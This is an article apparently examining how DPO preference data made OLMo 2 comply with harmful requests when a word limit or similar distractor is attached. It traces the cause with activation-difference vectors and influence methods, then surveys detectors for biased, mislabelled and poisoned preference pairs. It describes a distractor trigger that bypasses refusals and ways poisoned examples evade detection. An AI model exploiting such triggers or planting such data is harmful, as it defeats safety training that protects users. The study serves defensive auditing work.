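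Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. For a test set, they searched it for prompts with an added constraint of this kind, used GPT-5-mini to pick out those whose main request was harmful, and sampled 120. They generated 100 responses to each prompt, and GPT-5-mini judged which were harmful. The share of harmful responses rose sharply from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO model, but only when the prompt had a distractor. It also rose on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

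The change barely showed up in ordinary safety tests. In the developers' technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score fell from 94.6 before DPO to 93.7 after it, while its average over all tests rose from 51.4 to 55.9. Few teams would investigate a 0.9-point drop in safety alongside an overall gain of that size.

### From gradients to activation differences

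The team needed examples where DPO had clearly changed the model's answer. Grok 4, a language model from xAI, wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, and the team attached one to three distractors to each from a list of 12. Both checkpoints answered every request 100 times with the distractors and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity. The team kept a request only if the DPO checkpoint's answers scored above zero with the distractors and zero without them, and the SFT checkpoint's answers scored zero in both cases. Only 150 requests, fewer than 2%, met these conditions.

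For each of the 150 prompts, the team ran the SFT checkpoint over two texts, the DPO model's response and the SFT checkpoint's own. The behaviour vector is the average activation difference between them:

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\Big[a\big(x_i,y_i^{\text{DPO}}\big)-a\big(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $a(x,y)$ is the SFT checkpoint's mean activation in one layer over response $y$ to prompt $x$. Every preference pair $j$ has an activation difference of its own, and its score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

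$$d_j = a(x_j,y_w)-a(x_j,y_l), \qquad s_j = \frac{b^{\top}d_j}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

A score near 1 means that the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the DPO model's compliance differs from the SFT checkpoint's refusal. A score near −1 means that it differs in the opposite direction. All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint, so $b$ compares the same model's activations on two texts.

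The method replaces the gradient of a pair with the difference between the activations of its two responses. Kowal and colleagues derive the projection of this difference onto $b$ as a first-order approximation to influence. Dividing by the length of $d_j$ is doubtful because it removes the size of the difference from the score. If $b$ points along the first of two axes, differences of (0.1, 0.05) and (4, 2) both score 0.89, although the responses in the first pair are almost the same and probably change the model much less.

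Averaging the 150 vectors can also remove information specific to individual prompts. Suppose two prompts have behaviour vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4), where the first number represents compliance and the second represents the subject. Their average is (3, 0), which keeps the compliance and drops the subject. A pair with the difference (1, 0) then scores 1, while a pair that matches the first prompt exactly scores only 0.6. Xiao and Aranguri also tried comparing each pair with all 150 vectors separately and keeping the highest similarity, which would rank these two pairs in the opposite order.

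### Checking the direction by steering

Before using the vector to rank data, the team added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations while the model generated text. They tried layers 16 to 26 of the model's 32 and found the strongest effects at layers 19 and 20. Adding the vector at layer 20, multiplied by 2, reproduced the new behaviour. The checkpoint gave many more harmful responses to prompts with a distractor, but almost none to the same requests without one.

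This is good evidence that the ranking starts from something that can cause the behaviour. The steering test checks whether the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and removing the direction from the DPO model would show whether it is also necessary. The steering test used the same 120 prompts that were later used to measure the effect of retraining, so the choice of layer may suit those prompts slightly better than others.

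The vector is a direction in one layer and fills only one column of the pair-by-component table. It doesn't show which attention heads or neurons write along that direction, or how a word limit comes to affect a decision about harm. To find that out, an investigator would have to patch components on matched prompts with and without the distractor.

### The highest and lowest pairs

Most of the top-ranked prompts are requests for crude, explicit or demeaning content, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. In each of the top five pairs, the chosen response fulfils the request and the rejected one is a refusal. The highest-scoring pair, at 0.59, is a request for a comic trading card showing a real American football player in an undignified scene. The poem mocking a public figure's appearance is fourth, at 0.58.

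Among the pairs with the most negative scores, the labels favour refusal. In the lowest-scoring pair, at −0.63, the prompt asks for exaggerated insults about an annoying person in a fantasy world, and the chosen response declines. The pair with the raging critique of a children's television show scores −0.57. Some of the chosen refusals look as questionable as some of the chosen responses that comply.

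The top five pairs reward compliance with tasteless requests in general, and none resembles a plainly worded harmful request with a word limit at the end. If training on such pairs fully explained the behaviour, we would expect the DPO model to comply more often without a distractor too, but on the test prompts it did so barely more often.

### Editing the data and training again

Xiao and Aranguri changed between 3,000 and 30,000 of the top-ranked pairs, then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared the resulting models with one they had retrained on the unmodified data. The table shows the largest reductions they reported for each kind of change.

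| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse mathematics |
| Remove every pair involving four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

The study's main text reports that filtering did not hurt performance on XSTest, a test for unnecessary refusals, but its appendix reports slightly more refusals after both filtering and swapping. This is unsurprising because many of the edited pairs had taught the model to comply. The loss in mathematics grew with the number of swapped labels. Filtering had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following.

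The team also tested the first two repairs with two randomly chosen distractors on each prompt, including kinds not used in the main test. The general pattern held, but this check used only 10 prompts.

### Comparing the ranking with two alternatives

The first alternative was the gradient method LESS, adapted to DPO. The team trained the adapter on a random 5% of the pairs and averaged the scores from several checkpoints. Their target was a set of artificial preference pairs made from the same 150 prompts, with the harmful response marked as chosen.

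The second was a language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, which rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair. The team ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was. A version that also rated how well the responses followed instructions did no better, even though the trigger is an instruction.

| Ranking method | What it compares | Cost of ranking the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
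| Behaviour vector | Activation differences | 12 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| LESS for DPO | Gradients of the DPO loss | 128 GPU-hours, about $320 |
| Language-model judge | Toxicity of the two responses | About $500 |

The behaviour vector reduced harmful responses more than LESS or the judge when 30,000 pairs were removed, but less than either when the fewest pairs were removed. An investigator who wants a short list of pairs to read and correct by hand therefore has reason to prefer LESS or the judge. The behaviour vector is better for removing many pairs automatically.

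The costs in the table leave out building the behaviour vector. For that step, two checkpoints each answer 8,000 requests 100 times with distractors and 100 times without, which gives GPT-5-mini 3.2 million responses to score. The judge scored about 756,000 responses for $500, so at the same price per response this step would cost about $2,100, plus the computing time to generate the text. LESS used the same 150 prompts and so needs this step too, but the judge does not, so it may be the cheapest of the three methods for a single audit. A much smaller search for suitable prompts might have been enough.

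How harmful an example looks is different from how much it changes a model, which may explain why a toxicity judge did worse on data where the harm is easy to see. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a safety classifier, separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9998, against 0.917 for EK-FAC influence scores. Yet filtering by influence reduced the model's harmful answers at least as well as filtering by WildGuard. When all the training advice was bad, influence scores did clearly better than the classifier. Each result is an average over 12 training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

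Rosser and Lee got the opposite result in a test with planted bad examples. They mixed risky financial advice with harmless conversations, and a language-model judge found 97% of the bad examples. Removing the examples it selected reduced misaligned answers to zero. Removing those selected by a method based on Goodfire's, which compared shifts in activations between two models, left 6.1% of answers misaligned. Judges probably do best when the harm comes from one kind of text that they can recognise, as it did in this test. In the OLMo 2 data, the relevant pairs are mixed in with ordinary fiction, jokes and role-play, and a toxic chosen response did not necessarily make the model more compliant.

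Rosser and Lee's activation method removed slightly fewer bad examples than EK-FAC (4,058 against 4,249) but left only about half as many misaligned answers, so it evidently matters which bad examples are removed as well as how many.

### Wrong labels or a missing criterion

Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many of the top pairs are mislabelled. The swap alone is weak evidence for this, because reversing an influential pair should have a larger effect than deleting it, whether its label was right or wrong. The content of the pairs and the way Ai2 produced them are better evidence.

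OLMo 2's preference data follows a recipe from *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier Ai2 project. Several models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the chosen response, and a randomly picked lower-rated answer becomes the rejected one.

Suppose a refusal gets 1 for helpfulness, 1 for instruction-following and 5 for each of the other two, an average of 3. An answer that carries out a harmful request well might get 5, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.5, and become the chosen response. That label is correct under the developers' rubric and wrong only by a standard the rubric left out. The problem lies in the labelling rule, so a developer who corrected individual pairs would meet it again in the next dataset. The rule does not decide every case,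 though, because GPT-4o sometimes preferred refusals, as the lowest-ranked pairs show.

Relabelling 30,000 pairs by their similarity to one direction can also teach the model to refuse requests that many people would not call harmful. The mocking poem is unkind, for example, but swapping its label teaches the model to refuse satire. A developer who wants the model to keep accepting such requests would have to read the pairs near the top of the list or rate them again for harm.

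### Where the trigger may have come from

The distractor effect may come from the recipe. *Tulu 3* built some of its pairs specifically to teach models to obey constraints. It added constraints to existing instructions, collected real prompts that already had them, and created other pairs in which the rejected response breaks a constraint. About 98,000 of the 378,000 pairs for OLMo 2 (26%) come from sources labelled as instruction-following data. Training on so many of them could have taught the model to treat a constraint as a reason to produce the requested text. A refusal can meet a limit of fewer than 50 words, but it doesn't supply the message that the limit applied to.

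Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and one result counts against its simplest form. *Tulu 3* reports an automatic check of about 66,000 further pairs with added constraints, in which only about 26,000 of the chosen responses met those constraints. The labels in that part of the data therefore favour obeying constraints much less consistently than its name suggests. One could test the explanation directly by removing the instruction-following sources, repeating DPO, and measuring the behaviour with and without distractors.

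*2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists about 367,000 prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 378,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Goodfire studied the smaller model, but the dataset size it gives matches the larger model's. The listed difference is a set of 10,794 real prompts that contain constraints. If Goodfire used the larger mixture, it trained its models on extra examples of the kind that may matter here. The comparison between its edited and unedited runs would still be fair, but the ranking would partly describe data that the released 7-billion-parameter model was never trained on.

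### Removing whole source models

Twenty language models wrote the responses, so Xiao and Aranguri could also look for bad sources. For each model, they calculated what percentage of its chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest percentages.

They did this with four rankings: the behaviour vector, the variant that uses the highest of 150 similarities, and the two versions of the judge. Each gave a different set of four models. The 84% reduction came from the variant, so the most effective set did not come from the averaged vector, which gave the 63% and 78% reductions. The 84% figure is also the best of four results on the same 120 prompts, so it probably overstates the effect somewhat.

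Dropping four sources can remove a lot of data. Goodfire does not report how many pairs this removed, but if all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs, or around 139,000, would involve at least one of the four. That would be more than four times the 30,000 pairs removed in the filtering experiment, so an 84% reduction here would be less impressive than the 63% reduction there. Showing that these four models were especially responsible would require comparing the result with dropping other sets of four that had written a similar number of responses.

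Because the rankings disagree, it is risky to blame a particular model. A model may have a high percentage because it complies when others refuse, or because it wrote many responses to crude requests. Source filtering is still an attractive fix because a developer can apply it when generating new data, without scoring any pairs. Mathematics scores did not fall significantly, which suggests that the dataset had more data than it needed, at least for mathematics.

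### Looking for behaviours nobody has named

The ranking needs a known behaviour to start from. Goodfire also tried to discover behaviours by comparing a random sample of preference pairs with a random sample of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each prompt $i$, the team took the difference between the DPO model's response and the SFT checkpoint's, giving a separate behaviour vector $b_i$. They then calculated

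$$C_{ij} = \cos(b_i,\,d_j)$$

for every prompt $i$ and preference pair $j$, and displayed the results as a heatmap. Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the groups that are most alike, reordered the rows and columns so that similar ones lay side by side. A block of high values means that DPO changed the answers to a group of prompts in the same way that the labels in a group of pairs reward.

One block concerned formatting and another concerned longer greetings. Two more contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint had refused and the DPO model had answered. The matching preference pairs rewarded compliance in one of these two blocks and refusal in the other, where the model had shifted towards the opposite of the behaviour those pairs rewarded. A reader who saw only that last block might conclude that the data was sound.

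The clusters showed that DPO had made the model more compliant with harmful requests, but not what the trigger was. Requests with distractors were in the same clusters as harmful requests without them, and Goodfire does not claim that the technique would have found the original behaviour unaided. Part of the reason is probably that the trigger is in the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one's activations from the other's cancels much of what the prompt contributes. Finding the trigger requires comparing responses to the same request with and without some part of its wording.

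Random sampling can also leave rare behaviours out of the heatmap. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a behaviour, a sample of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including one. An investigator could sample more heavily from prompts where the two checkpoints' answers differ most, but would first have to generate answers to many more prompts.

Clustering can work better when a behaviour has distinctive content. In its later work on Dolci, Goodfire used SAE features to find a group of pairs about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses told the story and the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories readily. Goodfire also traced a general loss of refusals partly to pairs that used a fictional setting to justify a harmful request. Both patterns are visible in the text of the pairs, whereas the distractor effect is a relation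 between two parts of a prompt and may not form its own cluster.

### Is a list of 30,000 pairs a diagnosis?

The top 30,000 pairs make up 8% of the dataset, and removing them left more than a third of the behaviour. Removing so many pairs at once does not show that each one contributed, such as the pair ranked 25,000th. The behaviour vector was also weakest at the top of the list, where a diagnosis should be strongest.

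The behaviour could still depend on thousands of pairs that all reinforce it, in which case only a large cut would have a visible effect. But the same 63% reduction would also occur if 5,000 influential pairs were scattered among 25,000 irrelevant ones. Paulo and colleagues used a design that could distinguish these cases. They sorted their bad-advice data by influence, divided it into tenths and trained a separate model on each. Harmful answers generally rose with the influence score, from about 20 percentage points below the level for randomly chosen data to about 20 points above it, so the scores were informative across much of the ranking, not just at its extremes. A similar test for OLMo 2 would remove ranks 1 to 10,000, 10,001 to 20,000 and 20,001 to 30,000 in separate runs.

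Another experiment could test how much the behaviour vector adds to a simpler rule. It would collect all the pairs in which the chosen response complies and the rejected response refuses, then remove a random 30,000 of them. If that worked as well as using the vector, the activations would have served mainly as an easy way to detect refusals. If the vector worked better, it would have picked out the pairs within that group that matter most.

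The evidence indicates that pairs rewarding compliance over refusal on crude or harmful requests contributed to the new behaviour. Many of these pairs probably got into the dataset because the rubric had no harmlessness rating. This is enough reason for Ai2 or another developer to change how it rates responses. But the evidence doesn't explain why the behaviour depends on a word limit, so a developer who made that change would still have to test the new model on harmful requests with formatting instructions attached.

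## Finding mislabelled, biased and poisoned pairs

Goodfire's search of the OLMo 2 data began with a behaviour the team had already seen in the model. An auditor often has only a general suspicion, for example that labellers liked long answers too much or that somebody planted bad pairs. Whether a detector helps then depends on the share of bad pairs it catches and the share of good pairs it wrongly flags. To measure both, researchers usually alter some labels themselves and check which pairs the detector flags.

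### Labels that favour long or flattering answers

Min, Lee and colleagues, in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted two common labeller biases in sets of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. To imitate labellers who prefer long answers, they marked the longer response as chosen in 20% of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. To imitate labellers who prefer flattery, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each response was. They then reversed the label where the chosen response was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one, which changed 4.17% of the labels.

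They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each altered set and used DataInf to estimate how much each training pair raised the model's loss on a validation set chosen to represent unbiased judgement. For length, the validation set held 2,629 pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, and for flattery, 171 pairs whose chosen response was the less sycophantic one. They treated a training pair as suspect if giving it more weight would make the reward model worse on these validation pairs. They also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,536, which cut the storage for 100,000 pairs from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes and hardly changed the detection scores.

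The detector reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. The AUC is the chance that a reversed pair scores higher than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Four simpler detectors, which used the reward model's confidence or distances between activations, scored between 0.53 and 0.62. But even a detector with an AUC of 0.80 can produce many false alarms when few labels are wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

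| Planted bias | Labels reversed | AUC | False alarm rate when catching 80% | Flagged pairs that are really reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6.56% | 0.80 | 34% | 14% |
| Flattery | 4.17% | 0.71 | 51% | 6% |

The flagged list contains reversed pairs at about twice the rate of a random sample for length, and about one and a half times the rate for flattery.

None of the competing detectors compared the lengths of the two responses. Every pair reversed for length has a longer chosen response, so a word count would catch them all. It would also flag many good pairs, since the chosen response was longer in 57% of the validation split. Flagging a random 80% of the pairs with a longer chosen response would catch about 80% of the reversed pairs, with a false alarm rate of about 50%. Influence scores do better than that, but a word count alone would give an auditor some of the same benefit.

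A second test used the original HH-RLHF labels. Four annotators, two of whom also wrote the paper, compared responses without seeing the labels. They judged 47 of the 100 pairs that scored worst for length to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs, so the detector finds errors that nobody planted. In one flagged pair, a user asks how long it takes to become a US citizen. The chosen response rambles and gets the procedure wrong, while the rejected one is short and more accurate. The contrast was weaker for flattery, at 55 against 33. The 33% rate among random pairs suggests that people often disagree about which answer is better, so some of the 55 may be differences of opinion.

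### What the validation set decides

This kind of influence score measures how much a training pair disagrees with the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced the concise validation pairs with pairs in which the longer response was chosen, the AUC for length fell to 0.20, so the ranking was mostly reversed. An auditor whose validation labels have the same bias as the training labels would flag good pairs and miss the bad ones.

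The validation pairs also have to resemble the training data. With 145 concise pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.62, about the same as using the reward model's own confidence, which requires no validation set. The HelpSteer2 prompts come from real users and range from a single keyword to long instructions, while HH-RLHF consists mostly of plain questions. The validation set can be small, though, since detection stopped improving after about 50 pairs for length and 100 for flattery. If an expert carefully labels 100 pairs from the dataset under audit, those pairs will probably be more useful than a large set from another dataset.

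The choice of validation set also affects the repair. In the length experiment, the team reversed the labels of the worst-scoring 9.84% of pairs and retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on the validation pairs that favour short answers and fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on those that favour long ones. Weighted by size, overall accuracy rose from 47.1% to 49.3%, but even the model trained on unaltered labels reached only 49.0%, no better than guessing. The relabelling made the reward model favour shorter answers without clearly making it more accurate overall. The flattery repair looks better, with overall accuracy rising from about 64% to 70%, but in both experiments the team tested on pairs it had also used to compute the scores.

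If a labeller applies a bad rule consistently, correcting the rule may be easier than correcting the labels. In a simulation with HelpSteer2, a novice and an expert used the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted them differently. The novice labelled 8,218 pairs and the expert 432. Influence scores split the novice's pairs into a more helpful half and a more harmful half, and a linear classifier used the split to suggest new weights. The novice's agreement with the expert started at about 73% and improved by 15.8%. Real labellers would also score responses differently, which the simulation does not model.

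### When bad pairs are rare

Serious flaws are usually rarer than 4% or 6%. Suppose that 0.5% of 300,000 pairs are bad, and that a detector catches 80% of the bad pairs with a false alarm rate of 20%. It finds 1,200 of the 1,500 bad pairs, but also flags 59,700 of the 298,500 good ones. The auditor gets a list of 60,900 pairs, of which about 2% are bad. Reading them at one minute each would take 1,015 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person.

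In general, the share of flagged pairs that are really bad is

$$P = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of bad pairs in the dataset, $t$ is the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ is the false alarm rate. For half the list to be bad in this example, $f$ would have to fall from 20% to 0.4%. At the 34% that Min and colleagues measured for length, the list would grow to about 101,500 pairs.

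An auditor can shorten the list by reading only the top of the ranking, where bad pairs are usually more concentrated, or by running a second detector on the whole list. If the second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 12,900 pairs remain, of which 960 (7.4%) are bad. Independence is a strong assumption. An influence score and a projection onto a concept direction both depend on the same model's representations, so they probably share many mistakes. A language-model judge that reads the text is a better second detector.

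### Deleting pairs or swapping their labels

False alarms do much more harm if the developer acts on the list automatically. Deleting all 60,900 pairs would remove a fifth of the dataset, nearly all of it correctly labelled. Swapping their labels would correct 1,200 pairs but make 59,700 wrong, raising the number of wrong labels from 1,500 to 60,000. Even among the 100 pairs that scored worst for length, the annotators found 47 wrong labels, 38 correct ones and 15 ties, so swapping all 100 would have been only slightly better than leaving them alone.

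Retraining experiments also favour deletion. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. One of the best was a committee of six public reward models, which flagged a pair if most of them scored the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version of the data and used a separate reward model to score the new model's answers.

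| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs deleted | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Swapping labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, halved the score. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any data about them. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so a model learns nothing useful from preferring either one.

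Their results do not show how accurate the committee is, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong. The reward model that scored the answers may also favour the same kinds of answers as the committee. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, keeping only the 6,000 prompts with the most complex instructions did slightly better than the committee on two of the four datasets. That method ignores the labels, so some of the benefit of cleaning evidently comes from better prompts.

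Bad responses can also be corrected instead of deleted. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 28.5% of the time. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples lowered the rate to 26.8%, and rewriting the same examples with correct advice lowered it to 19.5%. Rewording the bad advice brought no clear benefit. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning data, so the result may not carry over to DPO. The nearest equivalent in DPO would be to write a good chosen response for pairs where both responses are poor, since swapping the labels would still leave a poor response as the chosen one.

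### Safety labels and the features of a reward model

Influence scores need validation pairs that someone trusts. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for wrong safety labels without such a set, using features from inside a reward model. They trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's activations. To find features related to safety, they calculated

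$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $h_i^+$ is the total activation of feature $i$ over all chosen responses and $h_i^-$ is its total over all rejected ones. The constant $C$, an average over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating. A feature counts as safe if $s_i$ is positive and unsafe if it is negative.

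Each pair then gets the score

$$\frac{\Phi(y_w)}{n_w}-\frac{\Phi(y_l)}{n_l},$$

where $\Phi$ is the total activation of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. If the chosen response has $\Phi=5$ over 20 tokens and the rejected one has $\Phi=-8$ over 40, the pair scores $0.25+0.20=0.45$. With the label reversed, it would score $-0.45$. The lowest-scoring pairs are the ones to remove.

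Removing the worst 4% and retraining raised the safety score on RewardBench by less than two points.

| Reward model | All pairs kept | Random 4% removed | 4% removed by reward difference | 4% removed by SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 96.5 |

The team tried removing five different amounts, between 2% and 10%. Removing 4% worked best, but it was picked using the test itself, which slightly inflates the result. The other four amounts gave gains of about 0.5 to 1.1 points. SAFER beat random removal every time in both models, so a small benefit does seem real. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger removals help less because they also discard rare borderline cases that the reward model learns from. The SAE also has to suit the task. With an SAE trained only on general text, removing 4% lowered the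 smaller model's safety score to 90.3.

The method counts a feature as safe when most of the labels it is checking favour that feature, so the score picks out pairs that go against the majority. This is suited to finding scattered mistakes, but it would fail on a dataset in which most labels on some subject were wrong. It would also be poor at finding a flaw in the labelling rule itself, such as the missing harmlessness rating behind the OLMo 2 label errors.

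The same scores show that a very small share of wrong labels can seriously damage a reward model's safety judgements while barely changing its scores for ordinary chat. An auditor therefore can't treat good general results as evidence that the safety labels are correct.

### Planted examples and the refusals that resemble them

Deliberately poisoned examples are harder to find because there may be very few of them. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations to test attribution methods. Each method scored the training examples against a separate set of known unsafe ones. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe responses, such as refusals, to harmful prompts. Developers add such examples to make models safer. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve. The attribution scores come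 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Detector | Without the safety examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| DataInf | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The two classifiers were almost unaffected. The attribution methods misidentified many of the safety examples as unsafe, apparently because the two kinds are alike in subject and style. The problem persisted in a larger model with 8 billion parameters, where similarity of activations scored 0.99 in the easy version, better than any classifier, but only 0.59 in the hard one. A developer who deleted the highest-ranked examples would remove some of the poisoned ones along with some that teach the model to refuse.

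These were single responses, and preference pairs can avoid the error. Suppose a model represents a response with two numbers, one for its subject and one for whether it complies. A harmful answer about weapons might be $(5, 1)$ and a refusal of the same request $(5, -1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, so a method that compares single responses can hardly distinguish them. Subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one removes the subject. The difference is $(0, 2)$ when the harmful answer is chosen and $(0, -2)$ when the refusal is chosen, and these vectors point in opposite directions.

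The influence score for DPO has the same property. It depends on the chosen gradient minus the rejected one, so swapping a training pair's label always reverses the sign of its score. Zhang and colleagues also use this difference for their validation pairs. The OLMo 2 ranking was consistent with the sign reversal, since pairs in which compliance was chosen over refusal were at the top and pairs with the opposite label were at the bottom.

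The sign removes only what the two responses share. Harmful answers tend to be long and detailed and refusals short and apologetic, so a target built from such pairs also contains a preference for length. A harmless pair in which a full answer is preferred to a curt one could then score highly too. If both responses refuse, or both comply, the sign may reflect little more than tone. Ranking pairs by the size of the score and ignoring its sign would bring back the original error, because pairs that push the model strongly toward refusal would rank alongside pairs that push it strongly toward compliance. Using the contrast in only the target or only the training examples is also unlikely to be enough. Epifano's target compared each misaligned answer with a corrected one, but the training examples were still single responses, and the resulting scores predicted the effect of deleting data no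 better than random scores did. No one has yet repeated Jiao and colleagues' test with preference pairs, so the case for the sign remains mostly theoretical.

Even when investigators know the subject of the poison, they may have to check much of the dataset to find all the poisoned examples. *f-INE* (2025) describes a method that accounts for random variation between training runs, and tests it on a small instruction dataset with planted biased examples about two political subjects. For one subject, the top 20% of the method's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% for a random order.

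### When a judge or a reader is enough

If a reader can recognise the flaw in a single response, a classifier or a language-model judge is usually a better detector than an attribution method. Epifano ranked all 13,698 training examples with a judge and with attribution methods. The judge's top 685 included one harmless example, while the best influence method's top 685 included 159. Rewriting the judge's selection also reduced misaligned answers further, to 22.3%, compared with 25.1% for the influence method's selection. The judge cost a few dollars, and scoring the examples with all the attribution methods took 11.7 hours on an H100 GPU.

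During development, the influence method's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects of deleting each of ten groups of examples, but on 20 new groups the correlation was $-0.05$. The new groups were hard to tell apart because each was a random sample with about the same amount of bad advice, and even the true labels had a correlation of only 0.04. The result is therefore weak evidence against influence functions in general, but stronger evidence that a detector's success on the data used to develop it is a poor guide to how well it will work on new data.

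The auditor still has to pick a suitable classifier. In Jiao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.27 on the easy version, far below WildGuard and below most of the attribution methods.

Judges do worse when the flaw depends on context or appears only when the two responses are compared. At the same false alarm rate, Min and colleagues' influence scores caught 14.8% more of the pairs reversed for flattery than GPT-4o did, but only 5.3% more of those reversed for length. The prompt asked the judges which response was more helpful and honest without mentioning the bias, and both judges date from 2024, so a current model with a specific question would probably do better. Yeh and Li also point out that when both responses are harmful, a judge that must choose one will agree with the label about half the time, and the pair then stays in the dataset.

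A judge also can't identify which bad examples matter most. On a dataset of only wrong career advice, Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that influence functions ranked highest, and misaligned answers fell from 45% to 40%. WildGuard's ratings captured only part of this difference. Attribution is most useful for ranking bad examples after a judge has separated them from good ones.

Reading a random sample may be enough to find a common flaw. If 0.5% of the pairs are bad and a reader would recognise one, reading 600 random pairs takes about ten hours and gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad pair. Any bad pairs found show that the flaw exists and can serve as examples for a judge or a validation set. If only 0.01% of the pairs are bad, the same chance requires reading about 30,000.

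### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

An auditor who doesn't know what somebody planted in the data can't build a validation set or a concept direction for it, but can look for the change in the model first. Zhong and Raghunathan's weight comparison found backdoors without a description of the trigger, as long as some text containing the trigger was available. This method requires a model that has already been trained on the suspect data.

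*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts misalignment from the content of training data before training begins, and passes its findings to a language-model classifier. Half of the 1,000 examples in one test set were ordinary questions and answers, a quarter were flattering business advice, and a quarter were deliberately poor coding answers. The classifier removed the bad examples more accurately with the forecast than without it. A second test used 1,000 examples that had passed content moderation, taken from UltraChat, a set of ChatGPT-written conversations that developers use for fine-tuning. Training on data filtered with the forecast added the least misalignment in all four models tested, tying with the plain classifier in one. The examples were again single responses rather than preference pairs, and half of the first test set was flawed, far more than someone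 would need to plant a behaviour.

Auditors can also compare sources, because preference data usually records who labelled each pair or which model wrote the responses. Suppose a committee of reward models disagrees with 15% of the labels in a dataset. A source with 3,000 pairs should then have about 450 disagreements, with a standard deviation of about 20. If 300 of that source's labels are deliberately wrong and the committee disagrees with 80% of them, the total rises to about 645, which is ten standard deviations above normal. The total can therefore expose a bad source even though the committee is unreliable on any single pair. Sources also differ for reasons other than bad labels, such as harder prompts, so the auditor would still have to read a sample from the unusual source. The comparison won't reveal bad pairs that are spread across many sources.

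Searching by content has a similar limit. Bhalla and colleagues planted their traits in about 5% of the preference pairs, ten times the share in the base-rate example. With a rarer flaw, such as a planted phrase, any judge may accept the label on each affected pair. These pairs look wrong only when compared with each other, so the auditor has to search for groups of pairs that share an unusual property, then train models with and without each group to see what changes.

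## Testing whether a trace is right

A trace ends with two predictions: which preference pairs changed the model's behavior, and which component they changed. An influence score estimates what would happen if one pair had slightly more or less weight near one checkpoint, but the investigator has not yet trained a model without that pair. To test the trace, the investigator has to edit the flagged pairs, retrain the model and compare the result with the predictions.

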